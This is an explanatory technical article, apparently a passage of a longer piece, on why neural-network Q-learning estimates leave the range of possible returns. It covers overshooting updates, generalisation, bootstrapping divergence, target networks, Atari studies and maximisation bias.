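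The title's claim that growing |Q| is not recoverable is also stronger than the data. The guard ended every run it flagged, so it is unknown whether those critics would have recovered. Bu and colleagues continued eight Ant runs to 200,000 steps. The guard stopped four of them, and in the other four, mean |Q| peaked between about 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold. Such recoveries were rare. Mean |Q| passed 10,000 in 246 SAC runs without gradient clipping, and it later fell more than tenfold from an earlier peak in only three of them.

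They then tested layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which rescales the outputs of a hidden layer separately for each input. They trained 32 pairs of Walker2d runs with four updates per step. Both runs in a pair used the same seed, but only one had LayerNorm in its critic. The guard stopped 17 of the 32 runs without LayerNorm and none of the 32 with it. LayerNorm reduced the early slope in 31 pairs, and the median slope fell from 0.160 to 0.121 per thousand steps. Similarly, Yue, Lu and colleagues found in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) that LayerNorm kept TD3's estimates stable when TD3 learned from a fixed dataset.

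The stability came with lower scores. In the 15 pairs where the guard stopped neither run, the median score near the end was 84.8 with LayerNorm and 251.7 without it. The results also don't show that LayerNorm kept the estimates in range. The median across runs of the highest mean |Q| was about 5,190 with LayerNorm and 182,000 without it. At γ = 0.99, even 5,190 is the return from a reward of about 52 at every step forever.

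Bu and colleagues chose a slope threshold on some Walker2d runs and tested it on others. Stopping runs with steeper slopes saved 9.9% of the computing time. But a threshold 5% below the best one lost time overall, and the threshold from Ant would have stopped 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs. Bu and colleagues estimate that it would take 584 further runs with the same settings to save as much time as the 64 runs used to set the threshold took.

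The results may not apply to other methods or to smaller networks. For TD3, the guard stopped Walker2d runs only at 16 updates per step, and at that setting the slope predicted failure no better than chance. In a small trial with DQN on a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, none of 172 standard runs reached the guard's threshold, a mean |Q| of 10,000, so there were no failures to predict.

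Bu and colleagues also trained SAC on Walker2d with standard networks (two hidden layers of 256 units) and smaller batches. At 16 updates per step, the guard stopped none of these 24 runs within 40,000 steps, whereas it stopped all ten runs with the large networks and batches within 30,000. Across the standard runs, the highest mean |Q| reached in each run had a median of 349 and a maximum of 2,290. These critics stayed bounded, but we can't tell from mean |Q| alone whether their individual estimates were within the return range.

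## Why a table stays inside the range and a network does not

If the Othello program in Exzone's Stack Overflow question had kept its Q-values in a table that started at zero, no value could have passed 1. A neural network can predict values outside the range even when every target is inside it. Computing the targets from the Bellman equation with a learning rate of 1 therefore did not rule out predictions above 3, although Exzone believed it did.

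### The proof for a table

Let L and U be the lower and upper ends of the range. Every final reward must lie between L and U, and so must r + γx for every non-final reward r and every number x between L and U.

Suppose every entry in the table starts between L and U. The largest entry for the next state is then also between L and U, so by the one-step check the target *y* is too. The update replaces the old entry Q with

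$$(1-\alpha)\,Q + \alpha\,y$$

If α is between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of two numbers between L and U, so it also lies between L and U. All other entries stay the same, so the whole table is still in range, and the same argument applies to every later update.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this proof for rewards between 0 and 1 and a table that starts between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). A table that starts outside the range can stay outside for a while, but its values remain bounded. In *Boundedness of Iterates in Q-Learning*, Gosavi gets a bound by dividing the largest reward or the largest starting value, whichever is bigger, by 1 − γ. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and a table that starts at 100, that bound is 10,000. In *Switching Theory for Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) uses a much tighter bound, the larger of the biggest starting value and r<sub>max</sub>/(1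 − γ), which is 100 in the same example.

The table's values stay in range without the shrinking learning rate that Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem requires, and even if the agent never tries some actions. An entry that is never updated keeps its starting value, which may be wrong but is in range. The maximum in a target can therefore select an unseen or illegal action without producing a value outside the range.

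A range calculated from a time limit can fail the one-step check. In Mountain Car, the lowest return in 200 steps is −86.6, but −1 + 0.99 × (−86.6) is −86.7. The values in a table that lists only position and velocity can therefore fall below −86.6, though never below −100. The range that stops at −86.6 passes the check only if the state includes the number of steps left.

Apart from that case, a table that starts in range can leave it only if the learning rate is above 1 or the targets are wrong. The tic-tac-toe table, for example, started at 0.6 with γ = 0.8. If the program failed to treat a winning move as final, the target for that move would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.48. The error would remain because no update would ever correct the 0.6. We can therefore test the code by running it with a table on a small version of the task. If the values still leave the range, the fault is in the rewards,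 the treatment of endings or our calculation of the range.

### What a network does instead of averaging

A network changes its estimates only through its weights. Let g(s, a) be the gradient of the estimate for state *s* and action *a*, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the estimate changes as that weight changes. A gradient step on half the squared error for (s, a) changes the estimate for any pair (u, b) by approximately

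$$\Delta Q(u,b) \;\approx\; \alpha\,\big[\,y - Q(s,a)\,\big]\; g(s,a)\cdot g(u,b)$$

The dot means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If the loss is the full squared error, the change is twice as large.

A table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own weight. Each gradient then has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the product is 1 for the pair we train and 0 for all others. This turns the formula into the averaging rule in the proof. In a network, the product of a gradient with itself can be far above 1, and its product with another pair's gradient can be any number, positive or negative.

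Nothing else in a standard Q-network keeps the estimates in range. The linear output layer has no limits, and the squared error depends only on the distance to the target. If the target is 0.9, an impossible estimate of 1.1 has a lower loss (0.04) than a possible estimate of 0.6 (0.09). The loss has no term for a state-action pair that is absent from the data.

### Straight lines beyond the data

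Suppose a game has results of ±1, the action is a single number, and the data contain only the actions 0 and 1, with targets 0 and −1. The straight line through these two points has zero loss, but it predicts −3 at action 3, which is below the range of possible returns, and 2 at action −2, which is above it.

Most Q-networks fit curves using ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Along any line through the input space, the network's output is made of straight pieces that join where a unit switches on or off. A network has finitely many units, so there is a last join, and beyond it the output continues at a constant slope.

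In practice, a ReLU network's predictions start to follow a nearly straight line just outside the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training data, along directions leading away from the origin. The fits always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their proof covers only two-layer networks in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, but they observed the same behaviour at other depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. The networks were trained on fixed targets, so the experiments did not test the moving targets of Q-learning.

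Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate well when the true function is linear and the data cover enough directions. But true Q-values can't rise or fall forever if the return range is bounded, so a linear extrapolation with any nonzero slope will eventually leave that range. Whether this happens within the allowed inputs depends on the slope and on how far those inputs extend beyond the data.

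*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) provides evidence from critics trained on recorded data from simulated robots. Each training target used the next recorded action, so no maximum could select an unseen action. The researchers then searched for the action with the highest estimate in each state. In a hopping-robot dataset, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the maximum length, but the highest-rated actions averaged 0.95. In three other datasets, the recorded actions averaged 0.81 to 0.84 and the highest-rated ones 0.98 or 0.99.

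We would expect this from straight-line extrapolation, because a line with a constant slope is highest at an edge of the allowed region. However, the comparison covers only the lengths of the actions, so it doesn't show whether any estimated value left the return range. Estimates could also be far too low at the opposite edge, where the line falls, and a search for the highest estimate would never find them.

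A DQN takes only the state as input, so it extrapolates across states. Suppose its output for one tic-tac-toe move is −0.2 times the number of opposing marks on the board. A real game has at most five such marks, so the estimate never falls below −1. A board with nine opposing marks, which no game can reach, would get −1.8, and a plot of estimates for all conceivable boards would include that value.

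### Steps that go past the target

The estimate for a pair in the data can also leave the range. For example, a network with one weight *w* and an input feature of 2 gives the estimate 2*w*. The weight starts at 0, the target is −1 and the step size is 0.4. The gradient is 2, so the weight changes by 0.4 × (−1) × 2 = −0.8, and the estimate goes from 0 to −1.6.

When a pair's own gradient appears on both sides of the product, the formula gives the fraction of the error that one step removes:

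$$\alpha\,\lVert g(s,a)\rVert^2$$

This fraction is the step size times the sum of the squared gradient entries, here 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fixed step size changes the output by an unpredictable amount because the gradient varies from one input to the next. Its method is to choose the desired fraction first, then divide it by the sum of the squared gradient entries to get the step size. The result is exact if the output is linear in the weights and approximate otherwise.

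If the fraction is between 0 and 1, the new estimate lies between the old one and the target, as in a table. If the fraction is above 1, the new estimate overshoots the target, and it leaves the range if the target is close enough to a limit. If the fraction is between 1 and 2, the overshoot shrinks each time the same target comes up again. In the example, the estimates are 0, −1.6, −0.64 and −1.22, and they settle at the target, −1. If the fraction is above 2, the overshoot grows. With a step size of 0.6, the fraction is 2.4 and the estimates are 0, −2.4, 0.96 and −3.74.

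The squared gradient is a sum over all weights, so large networks can reach these values at small step sizes. For the weights of the last layer, the gradient is the output of the last hidden layer. If that layer has 2,048 units and their squared outputs average 1, these weights alone contribute 2,048 to the sum, and a step size of 0.001 gives a fraction above 2.

Averaging the loss over a batch reduces the risk. In a batch of 32, an unusual transition has only 1/32 of the influence it would have alone, although 32 very similar transitions add up to a full step. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) removed this protection by training DQN once on each new transition and then discarding it. The median score on 58 Atari games stayed close to that of random play, even with the best of 30 settings for each game. Oversized steps may be part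 of the reason, but the agent also lost the random mixing of old and new experience. The experiment measured scores, so it doesn't show how far the Q-estimates moved.

Most Q-networks train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. The fraction must then include these divisors, so it can be large when recent gradients were small. Adam's first update moves each weight by about the step size, however small the error is. With a feature of 2 and a step size of 0.1, that update would move an estimate of −0.99 to −1.19 when the target is −1. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), researchers consider Adam a main source of instability when agents learn from one transition at a time.

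Momentum can make an estimate overshoot its target even if every step is small. An optimiser with momentum adds a share of its previous step, often 0.9, to each new one. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and the target is −1, with a feature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, so that each gradient alone removes a tenth of the error. Without momentum, the estimate reaches −0.61 after nine updates and never passes −1. With a momentum of 0.9, it passes −1 on the fifth update and reaches −1.60 on the ninth before it turns back.

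The target in this example stays fixed, but in Q-learning it moves, so the optimiser also repeats steps towards out-of-date targets. *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2021) demonstrates this problem and partly corrects it. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and Gilitschenski, 2024) reports inflated Q-values early in training and links them to momentum acting on the estimates for unseen actions.

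### Pairs that receive no correction

Well before DQN, Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, named the unpredictable side effects of shared weights as what seemed to be the main reason why Q-networks learned slowly and unreliably. (His network's outputs could not leave the interval from 0 to 1, so the side effects could make its values wrong but not impossible.)

In a network with two weights, training one pair can push another pair's estimate out of range. Pair A has features (1, 0) and pair B has features (1, 1). The weights are 0 and −1, so the estimates are 0 for A and −1 for B. We train only A, with a target of −1 and small steps. The first weight goes to −1, and the second doesn't move because A's second feature is 0. A's estimate now matches its target of −1, but B's has fallen from −1 to −2, which is out of range even though the target was in range and no step was too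 large.

If B were also in the data, training would bring the weights to −1 and 0, which give −1 for both pairs. Riedmiller relied on this kind of correction. He stored every transition and retrained on all of them together, so that an update for new data could not overwrite what the network had learned from old data. Replay in DQN has a similar effect, but neither method can correct the value of a pair that is missing from the stored transitions.

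In a DQN, each action has its own weights in the last layer, but all actions share the earlier layers. If the agent never marks occupied squares, no target corrects the output for a square on boards where it is occupied. That output still changes, because training on the same square on other boards changes the output's own weights, and training on any other move changes the shared layers. Exzone's program, by contrast, gave −1 for illegal moves, and their estimates quickly settled near −1.

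The side effects are large. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in DQN-type agents on Atari, a single update changes the highest-rated action in about 10% of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the answers were wrong by about three orders of magnitude. The 10% figure doesn't measure how far the values moved, because a small shift can reverse the order of two nearly equal estimates. The side effects can also weaken during training. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured the product of two samples' gradients and found that bootstrapping often leads to weights for which this product is small, so the network generalises less from one state to another.

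The sign of the error determines whether other estimates rise or fall. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling* describes how a new network outputs values near zero, so training it towards positive targets also raises the estimates for unseen actions whose gradients resemble those of the recorded ones. By the same formula, negative targets lower them. In a task where most rewards are penalties, we should therefore expect the estimates for unseen actions to drift downwards early in training, even though the data contain no evidence that those actions are bad.

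To tell which of these effects is at work, we can copy the network and its optimiser state, then compute fixed targets for one batch. We record the estimates for the batch and for a separate group of pairs before and after one update. If an estimate in the batch moves by more than its error, the step is too large, or momentum or the other transitions in the batch have added to the movement. Movement in the separate group comes from shared weights and momentum. We then train the copy on many more batches with fixed, in-range targets and a small step size. If the estimates in the data settle inside the range but those for unseen actions settle outside it, the network is extrapolating, and a smaller step size won't help.

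## How bootstrapping enlarges a small error

In the examples so far, a network produced impossible values even though every target was inside the range. Once such a value becomes part of a target, training pulls other estimates towards it. Suppose a board game gives ±1 at the end, γ is 0.99, and the highest estimate in some position is −3. The move that leads to this position gets a target of 0.99 × (−3) = −2.97, and the move before that later gets a target of about −2.94.

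In a table, the impossible value spreads to earlier moves but can't grow. It shrinks by 1% per move, and it disappears if the agent plays on from the position often enough to correct the entries there. A network can enlarge the error, because the update that pulls the earlier estimate towards −2.97 may also push the later one below −3, which lowers the next target.

### Two states and one weight

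*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) contains a counterexample that researchers still use to explain this growth. The version in the paper by van Hasselt and colleagues has two states, each with only one action, so one value per state is enough. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0 and any other number is outside the range. Both estimates depend on a single weight *w*: the first state's is *w* and the second's is 2*w*.

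Suppose *w* starts at −0.1, γ is 0.99, the step size is 0.1, and training updates only the first state. That state's estimate is −0.1, and the second state's estimate is −0.2, so the target is 0.99 × (−0.2) = −0.198. The update closes a tenth of the gap, moving *w* to −0.1098. But this also lowers the second state's estimate to −0.2196, so the new target is −0.2174. The target has moved 0.0194 further away, about twice the 0.0098 that the estimate moved towards it.

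Every later update does the same thing on a larger scale:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) \;=\; \big[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big]\,w \;=\; 1.098\,w$$

| Updates | First state's estimate | Second state's estimate | Target for the first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | −0.200 | −0.198 |
| 1 | −0.110 | −0.220 | −0.217 |
| 10 | −0.255 | −0.509 | −0.504 |
| 50 | −10.7 | −21.4 | −21.2 |
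| 100 | −1,149 | −2,298 | −2,275 |

After 100 updates, both estimates are more than 1,000 below the only possible return, although no reward was ever negative. If *w* starts at +0.1, the estimates grow by the same amount in the positive direction. The direction therefore depends only on the sign of the initial error, which is random in a new network. A smaller step size only slows the growth. At 0.01, the estimates take about 960 updates to grow as much as they do here in 100. The growth stops only if γ is at most 0.5, because the target is then no further from zero than the estimate.

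The gradient products from the previous section give a similar test for a network. Let δ be the gap between target and estimate for a transition from (s, a) to (s′, a′). One small update on that transition changes the gap to approximately

$$\delta\,\Big[\,1 + \alpha\big(\gamma\, g(s,a)\cdot g(s',a') \;-\; \lVert g(s,a)\rVert^2\big)\Big]$$

The squared gradient measures how far the estimate moves towards the target, and the other product measures how far the target moves in the same direction. In the two-state example these are 1 and 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the gap grows. To test a real network, we can make one small update to a copy of it on a stored transition, then recompute the target from the updated weights. If the target has moved further than the estimate, repeating the update won't close the gap.

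### What happens when the second state is updated too

The calculation above ignored what happens after the second state. In the full example, the agent stays there with some probability and otherwise the episode ends. Let the chance of ending be 1 in 10 at each step. There are now three kinds of transition, and with a step size of 0.1 an update on each one multiplies *w* by a fixed number:

- From the first state to the second: 1.098.
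- From the second state to itself: 0.996. The target is 0.99 × 2*w*, slightly closer to zero than the estimate of 2*w*.
- From the second state to the end: 0.6. The target is the reward alone, which is 0.

An on-policy agent updates on every transition as it happens. Each episode contains one transition of the first kind, one ending, and an average of nine repeats of the second state. Together, these updates multiply *w* by at most 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, so *w* shrinks towards its correct value of 0. The ending causes most of the shrinkage because it is the only transition whose target doesn't contain an estimate.

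If training instead samples the two states equally often, only one update in twenty uses a transition that ends the episode. On average, *w* then grows by about 5% with every pair of updates. To stop the growth, it would be enough to update the second state between two and three times for each update of the first, and an on-policy agent updates it ten times. Whether *w* grows therefore depends on the proportions in which training samples the transitions, which a replay memory can change.

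Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. In the two-state example, sharing a weight between the states is function approximation, using an estimate in the target is bootstrapping, and neglecting the second state makes the updates off-policy.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that on-policy updates converge with probability 1 when the estimates are linear in the weights, the policy is fixed, no feature is a combination of the others, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. They report that for any other way of sampling the states, there is some task and set of features for which the estimates diverge. They also describe a nonlinear formula whose values diverge even with on-policy updates, but they call it somewhat contrived and leave open whether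 a neural network could diverge in the same way.

Values can converge and still lie outside the range of possible returns. For one-step targets, the proof shows that the final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best linear fit, or 100 times when γ is 0.99. This error is an average over states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one, so the error at a rarely visited state can be much larger.

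More flexible estimates can also help. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable number *u* to the example, so that the estimates are *w*(1 + *u*) and *w*(2 + *u*). They started *u* at 0 and sampled the two states equally often. The original version diverges under that sampling, but with the extra number, the estimates first grew and then returned to 0.

Each pair of updates changes *u* by an amount proportional to *w*², so at first *u* rises whether *w* is negative or positive. As *u* rises, the ratio of the second estimate to the first falls from 2. With a 1 in 10 chance of ending and very small steps, the ratio is about 1.16 when *u* reaches 5.3. From then on, the corrections at the second state outweigh the growth from the first, and *w* shrinks. If *w* starts at −0.1, the second state's estimate falls to about −35 before rising again.

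The extra number does not help if training never updates the second state. The estimates then settle near −9,800 and −9,900, although both true values are 0. The first estimate is 0.99 times the second, which exactly matches its target, so the training loss is zero.

### Older targets and longer returns

A target network doesn't stop the growth in the two-state example. Between copies, the target stays fixed at 1.98 times the last copied weight, so training becomes ordinary least-squares regression, as *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) explains. But this regression moves *w* towards a value nearly twice as far from zero, and the next copy sets the target at 1.98 times the new *w*. If the program copies the weights every ten updates, *w* goes from −0.1 to −13.9 after 100 updates, compared with −1,149 without a target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that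 the weights still diverge, only more slowly.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about a related bootstrapping method. A target network makes the estimates change more steadily but doesn't change where they end up. If off-policy data make the underlying update unstable, adding a target network doesn't fix the instability.

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*. They prove that off-policy learning with nonlinear estimates converges under mild regularity conditions if the interval between copies is well tuned. These conditions must exclude the two-state example, where no interval works for any step size between 0 and 1. A target network can therefore stabilise an unstable run in some tasks and only delay the growth in others, and we can't tell which is happening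 from how long it takes for trouble to appear.

Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, show that the target network acts as a hidden penalty term in training, and report better results after replacing it with an explicit penalty that is easier to tune. In the control tasks of *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020), Q-learning also performed well without a target network, and worse with one.

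Longer returns reduce the bootstrapping itself. An n-step target adds up the next *n* rewards and only then uses an estimate, which it multiplies by γ<sup>n</sup>:

$$y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

In the two-state example, some episodes end before the *n* steps are over, and their targets contain no estimate. With a 1 in 10 chance of ending, the average target for the first state is 2 × 0.99<sup>n</sup> × 0.9<sup>n−1</sup> times *w*. This multiplier is 1.98 for n = 1, 1.25 for n = 5 and 0.99 for n = 7. With seven or more steps, the target is closer to zero than the estimate, so the estimates shrink even if training never updates the second state. If episodes never ended, discounting alone would take 69 steps to bring the multiplier below 1.

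*Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves in general that off-policy learning of linear estimates of a fixed policy's values converges once *n* is large enough. The two versions of the example show that how large *n* must be can vary greatly between tasks.

### The same mechanism with many states

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, wrote the average update of a deep Q-network as a change in all its Q-values at once. For a finite number of state-action pairs and small steps, the new values are approximately

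$$Q_{\theta'} \;\approx\; Q_\theta + \alpha\, K_\theta\, D_\rho\, \big(\mathcal{T}^*Q_\theta - Q_\theta\big)$$

Here Q<sub>θ</sub> lists the estimate for every pair. The term in brackets is the gap between each pair's average Q-learning target, which is bootstrapped, and its current estimate. D<sub>ρ</sub> multiplies each gap by ρ, the pair's share of the stored data, so a pair absent from the data contributes nothing. K<sub>θ</sub> is a table of gradient products, one for each combination of two pairs, and it produces the generalisation by spreading each gap to the other estimates.

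The two-state example fits this formula. The first state's gap is 0.98*w*, and D<sub>ρ</sub> removes the second state's gap because training never samples that state. K<sub>θ</sub> then applies the remaining gap to the first state with weight 1 and to the second with weight 2. Because the three factors are multiplied, changing any one of them can slow or stop the growth.

Achiam and colleagues then ask when this update is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two lists of Q-values reduces the largest difference between them by at least a fixed factor. Repeated updates then lead to the same final values from every starting point. For linear estimates, where K doesn't change during training, they prove that two conditions are sufficient. Both must hold for every pair *i*:

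$$\alpha\,\rho_i K_{ii} < 1, \qquad \sum_{j\neq i}\rho_j\,|K_{ij}| \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}\;\rho_i K_{ii}$$

The first condition limits the step size so that an update doesn't carry an estimate past its target. The second limits generalisation. With γ = 0.99, the combined influence of all other pairs on pair *i* can be at most 1/199 of the pair's influence on itself. If the data contain 1,000 pairs that appear equally often, the average influence of one other pair can be at most about five millionths of the pair's own. Two nearly identical screens in a video game would violate this condition. It also fails if the data omit any pair that shares weights with others.

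Achiam and colleagues call the second condition "extremely restrictive" and say that it may not explain why linear methods usually work. A network that violates it will not necessarily diverge. The on-policy version of the two-state example violates it by a wide margin and converges anyway. The analysis is more useful as a list of what can go wrong, and they derive four failure modes from it:

- The learning rate is so high that the formula no longer describes the update, and the Q-values change in ways that have little to do with their targets.
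- The formula holds, but the steps are large enough to overshoot the targets and enlarge differences between Q-values.
- The network generalises too strongly, so that an update for one pair moves many others too far.
- The data contain few or no examples of some pairs. Only generalisation changes the estimates for these pairs, and bootstrapping then spreads their errors to the rest.

These failures can reinforce each other. A network that generalises little would leave the estimates for missing pairs near their starting values, which makes other estimates wrong but not necessarily unstable. If the network generalises strongly, a rise in the estimates for common pairs also raises those for missing pairs. These higher estimates then raise the targets for the common pairs, and the cycle repeats. Achiam and colleagues describe only this upward cycle. The same formula can also produce a downward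 cycle, but a low estimate enters a Q-learning target only if no other action in that state has a higher one.

K was computed for newly initialised networks on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robot tasks, to see how strongly real networks generalise. ReLU networks commonly had the largest ratio of products between different pairs to each pair's product with itself, and deeper networks had larger ratios than shallow ones. Width had no clear effect on the ratio, but it increased each pair's product with itself, which makes overshooting more likely at a given step size.

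They also built a method, PreQN, that calculates K for each training batch and cancels its effect, so that each estimate in the batch moves towards its own target. PreQN used no target network and only one critic. With sine functions in place of ReLU units, it was stable on five simulated robot tasks and performed about as well as the standard methods TD3 and SAC, better on some tasks and worse on others. With ReLU units it sometimes diverged, until the researchers lowered the learning rate, which reduced performance somewhat. These results support the idea that generalisation contributes to the growth, but they also show that correcting it within a batch isn't enough, because the estimates for pairs outside the batch still move.

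### How often Atari agents leave the range

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, repeating each three times, for a total of more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each. The combinations covered four ways of computing the target, three return lengths (1, 3 and 10 steps), four network sizes, and seven ways of sampling from the replay memory.

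A run counted as soft-diverging if its largest absolute Q-value exceeded 100. One extreme estimate is enough to pass this threshold, and a run that stayed below it may still have had Q-values outside the range of returns possible in its game. Because the measure ignores the sign, the results also don't show how many runs had values that were too low rather than too high.

The four targets differ in which network chooses the next action and which one supplies its value:

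| Method | Chooses the action | Supplies the value | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | target network | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | target network | target network | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | current network | target network | about 10% |

When the same network both chooses and evaluates actions, the target tends to be too high, because the action with the highest estimate is often one whose value is overestimated. Inverse double Q-learning reduces this bias but still takes the value from the network being trained, so the drop from 61% to 33% suggests that the bias caused many of the failures. Double Q-learning also uses different networks to choose and evaluate, but it takes the value from the older copy. The further drop to about 10% suggests that the delay helps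 too. A target network therefore did more in these games, at least within 20 million frames, than in the two-state calculation, where it only postponed the growth.

Return length had the largest effect. Soft divergence occurred in 94% of Q-learning runs with one-step returns and in 21% with ten-step returns. Since the overall rate was 61%, the rate for three-step returns must have been about 68%. The other three methods also became more stable with longer returns.

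With Q-learning, the rate was 53% for small networks and 67% for larger ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, predicting that larger networks would behave more like tables, with less interference between states. With double Q-learning, the rate stayed at about 10% for all network sizes. Larger networks still achieved better game scores.

They also varied the strength of prioritised replay, which samples a transition more often if its last error was large. This moves the training data further from what the agent's own policy would produce. From no prioritisation to the strongest setting, the rate at which Q-values left the range of possible returns rose from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. A standard correction, which gives frequently sampled transitions less weight in the update, reduced the problem somewhat.

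No estimate in any of the runs became too large for the computer to represent. Q-values often rose above a million early in training, but they typically fell back below 100. The two-state example extended with the number *u* behaves the same way. The simple version keeps growing. Multiplied by 1.098 at each update, a starting value of −0.1 would exceed the range of 32-bit numbers after about 970 updates, and the Atari agents made more than a million.

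The optimiser may be part of the reason. All these agents used Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the step size (here 0.0001) however large the error. The output of a network with four layers of weights can then grow at most roughly as the fourth power of the number of updates, which is fast enough to reach a million but far slower than exponential growth. Van Hasselt and colleagues didn't vary the optimiser, so their experiment can't separate this explanation from the others.

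### What has changed since 2018

The largest network in these experiments had two convolutional layers and 512 hidden units, and the agents updated it once every four steps. The recoveries in particular may not carry over to agents with larger networks or more frequent updates. They were rare in Bu and colleagues' stress test, where the critics were much larger and were updated more often. The two studies also differ in method and task, so we can't say which difference matters most. But it is reasonable to wait for the values to return to the possible range only if the agent resembles the ones that recovered.

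Later work has also weakened the case that a target network is essential. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyses mathematically why LayerNorm, together with a penalty on large weights, stabilises bootstrapped learning. The paper uses this analysis to build PQN, a Q-learning method with no target network or large replay memory. It reports that PQN performs very well across a wide range of tasks and trains on Atari about 50 times faster than traditional DQN.

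PQN changes all three factors in Achiam and colleagues' formula. LayerNorm affects how the network generalises. The agent collects fresh data from many copies of the environment at once, so the data stay close to its current policy. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) describes how the Atari version replaces one-step targets with λ-returns, which combine returns of different lengths and so depend less on any single estimate. So PQN's stability doesn't show that an older DQN would be stable if we added LayerNorm and removed its target network, since that agent would still learn from old data with one-step targets.

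## Predictions above the highest possible return

In the two-state example, the sign of the first error determined whether the estimates rose or fell. In Q-learning, they are more likely to rise, because the target uses the maximum estimate, and an estimate that is too high is more likely to be the maximum than one that is too low.

### The bias of a maximum

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this effect. Suppose all *m* actions in the next state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The errors average zero, but the maximum picks the largest of them. The largest error is below *x* only if all *m* errors are, which has probability ((x + ε)/2ε)<sup>m</sup>. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest error,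 and its average is

$$\int_{-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} x\,\frac{m}{2\varepsilon}\left(\frac{x+\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}dx \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

We can check this without the integral. The *m* errors divide the interval from −ε to ε into *m* + 1 gaps with the same average length, 2ε/(m + 1). The largest error is one gap below ε, so on average it equals ε − 2ε/(m + 1), which matches the result from the integral.

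With four actions, the highest estimate is therefore 0.6ε too high on average. The target multiplies it by γ, so at γ = 0.99 each target is about 0.59ε too high. If the same thing happens at every later step, the biases add up. Writing *c* for the average largest error, the total is

$$\gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 c + \dots \;=\; \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

| Actions | Average largest error | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.99 |
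|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33ε | 3.0ε | 33ε |
| 4 | 0.60ε | 5.4ε | 59ε |
| 9 | 0.80ε | 7.2ε | 79ε |
| 18 | 0.89ε | 8.1ε | 89ε |

These totals are worst cases, because they require equally good actions in every state, new errors of the same size at every step, and a path that never ends. If one action is clearly better than the others, the bias almost disappears. With two actions, the bias is 0.33ε when their true values are equal, 0.04ε when they differ by ε, and zero when they differ by 2ε or more, because the better action then always has the higher estimate. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expect a large bias in navigation tasks, where many movements lead to almost equally good places, and a small one in games, where few moves are usually good.

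Small errors can still push a game's estimates out of range. Suppose an agent wins on its thirtieth move, the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and four moves are equally good at every turn. If ε is 0.05, the 29 bootstrapped targets raise the first move's estimate from its true value of 0.75 to about 1.50. To reach 3, as in Exzone's Othello program, ε would have to be about 0.15. A half-trained network could plausibly have errors that large, but a game is less likely to offer four equally good moves at every turn.

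The order of the estimates in this example is a bigger problem than their size. The winning move has a value of 1 and the first move has 1.50, so the estimates rise with distance from the win, and an agent that follows them may delay winning. Thrun and Schwartz show that this reversal occurs when γ is above 1/(1 + c), which is 0.971 here. They also consider a milder case, in which the agent has learned every later value on the path correctly and only the first is biased. Even then, with five actions, a path of 60 steps and a final reward of 1, Q-learning should fail at any discount factor unless ε is below about 0.0094.

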